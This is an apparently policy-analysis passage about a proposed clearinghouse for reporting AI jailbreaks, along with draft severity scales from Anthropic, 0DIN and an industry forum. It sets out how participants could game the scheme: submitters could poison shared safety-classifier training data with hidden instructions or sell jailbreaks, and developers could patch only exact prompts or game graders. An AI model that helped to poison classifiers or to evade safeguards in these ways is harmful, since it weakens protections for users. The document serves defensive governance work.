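Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks and pass them to every affected developer. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled shared software flaws since 1988. The FLARE-AI form can already send reports to the center. Longpre and Appel made a similar proposal earlier in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They also wanted developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, because usage policies can forbid the testing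 that finds jailbreaks.

The clearinghouse would have four functions, and a dishonest participant could try to exploit each of them.

The clearinghouse would accept reports all year and verify each submitter's identity. Verification would make it harder for one person to use dozens of accounts, but it would not reveal anyone's intentions. A submitter could collect a bounty and also sell the jailbreak to criminals, or hide instructions in it to corrupt a classifier, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. A developer could pay contractors to search for jailbreaks only in its rivals' models. It could also keep the worst flaws in its own models from reaching the clearinghouse by offering higher bounties through its own programme, under an NDA.

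Identity checks would also exclude people who need to stay anonymous, such as employees. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers accept anonymous reports. The clearinghouse could also accept them, but keep them out of shared training data until its own staff have reproduced the flaw and written new examples.

The clearinghouse would grade the severity of every jailbreak by one published standard, and outside specialists would check the most serious ones. This would stop a developer from quietly marking down reports about its own model, but the developer could still argue for a lenient standard, since all the frontier companies would help write it. A developer that heard about a jailbreak early could also block the exact prompt before the graders tried it, then claim that the flaw had never existed. To guard against this, the clearinghouse could test each jailbreak through ordinary accounts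 as soon as the report arrives and keep dated records of the results.

A submitter can also game a published standard. 0DIN lets registered researchers check their results against its 70% pass mark before they submit. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a test that scores an answer about a biological weapon by detecting expected steps and figures. Such a test is quick and consistent, but it could pass an answer that includes the expected details even though the answer would not work. Specialists would catch some of these answers, but they would be expensive and might leak any dangerous answers they review.

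The clearinghouse would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the flaw before anything became public. A submitter unhappy with the bounty could threaten to publish early. A developer could use the warning to attack a rival's model, or leak the jailbreak to embarrass the rival. A developer could also block one prompt, announce a fix and leave the underlying weakness in place. To detect this, the clearinghouse would need to test variations of the jailbreak the developer had not seen.

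Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse could host shared datasets for training safety classifiers. This would help small developers most, but it would let a poisoner reach many companies through one submission. Users of a shared dataset would also have the same blind spots, whereas developers that now collect their own jailbreaks make different mistakes. The clearinghouse could reduce the danger by quarantining items before adding them to the training data.

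Participating developers would fund bounties for researchers who report jailbreaks, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. A researcher could split one discovery into several reports to collect several bounties. Two friends could also report the same discovery in different words and each claim it.

The published figures would also lead to misleading comparisons. Suppose two models are equally easy to jailbreak, but 200 people test one and 20 test the other. If each person finds one jailbreak, the first model will appear ten times worse. A developer could improve its figures by suspending the accounts of people who test its model, or by paying researchers to concentrate on a competitor's. Running the same attacks on every model, as FAR.AI did, is a fairer way to compare them. It would be more useful for the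 clearinghouse to publish how long developers take to fix flaws, provided its own staff decide when a flaw is fixed.

Some of the benefits don't require a new organisation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and report how often their managers overrule that expert. They also want developers to share jailbreak data regularly through the Forum and publish how much they use it for this. A dishonest developer could still ignore these rules, but outsiders would have a better chance of noticing.

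### Attempts at a common severity scale

Developers and governments also lack a shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 exposed this gap. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

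The level depends on the total score for four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every security scanner can find the flaw. A pool therefore needs to store the date of each score and the tools the grader compared the jailbreak against, or old and new scores will not be comparable.

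Graders may raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result, but a developer that does its own grading can still choose low scores at the start. The easiest way would be to claim that other tools already offer the same help, since that alone can reduce the result to CJS-0.

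A jailbreak also gets no points for availability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so an NDA can lower the total severity score of a company's flaws. Counting availability makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, because fewer attackers know about a secret jailbreak. But it makes the total a poor basis for comparing companies, since the one with the strictest NDA could appear to have the mildest flaws. A submitter could also raise a score by publishing the jailbreak. Reporting the four scores separately would make both effects visible.

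0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Up to 4 points depend on how many models and vendors the jailbreak affects, and the other 6 are split equally between how well it adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for the number of models affected, so a jailbreak that works on every company's model could rank lower on Anthropic's scale than on 0DIN's, even though such jailbreaks most need sharing. Anthropic's scale also covers only cyberattacks, so a company that finds a jailbreak for biological weapons has to describe it in some other way.

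Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Forum had since proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak by the new capabilities it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely match three of the four questions in Anthropic's draft. If the Forum's members adopt the system, they could use the ratings to decide which jailbreaks to share first.

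Three of the Forum's members are also planning a separate organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be an industry self-regulator, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Such a body could require its members to use one severity scale and report how quickly they fix jailbreaks. But if it had no independent graders, the companies would still be judging flaws in their own models, and a researcher who disagreed with them would need somewhere else to appeal.
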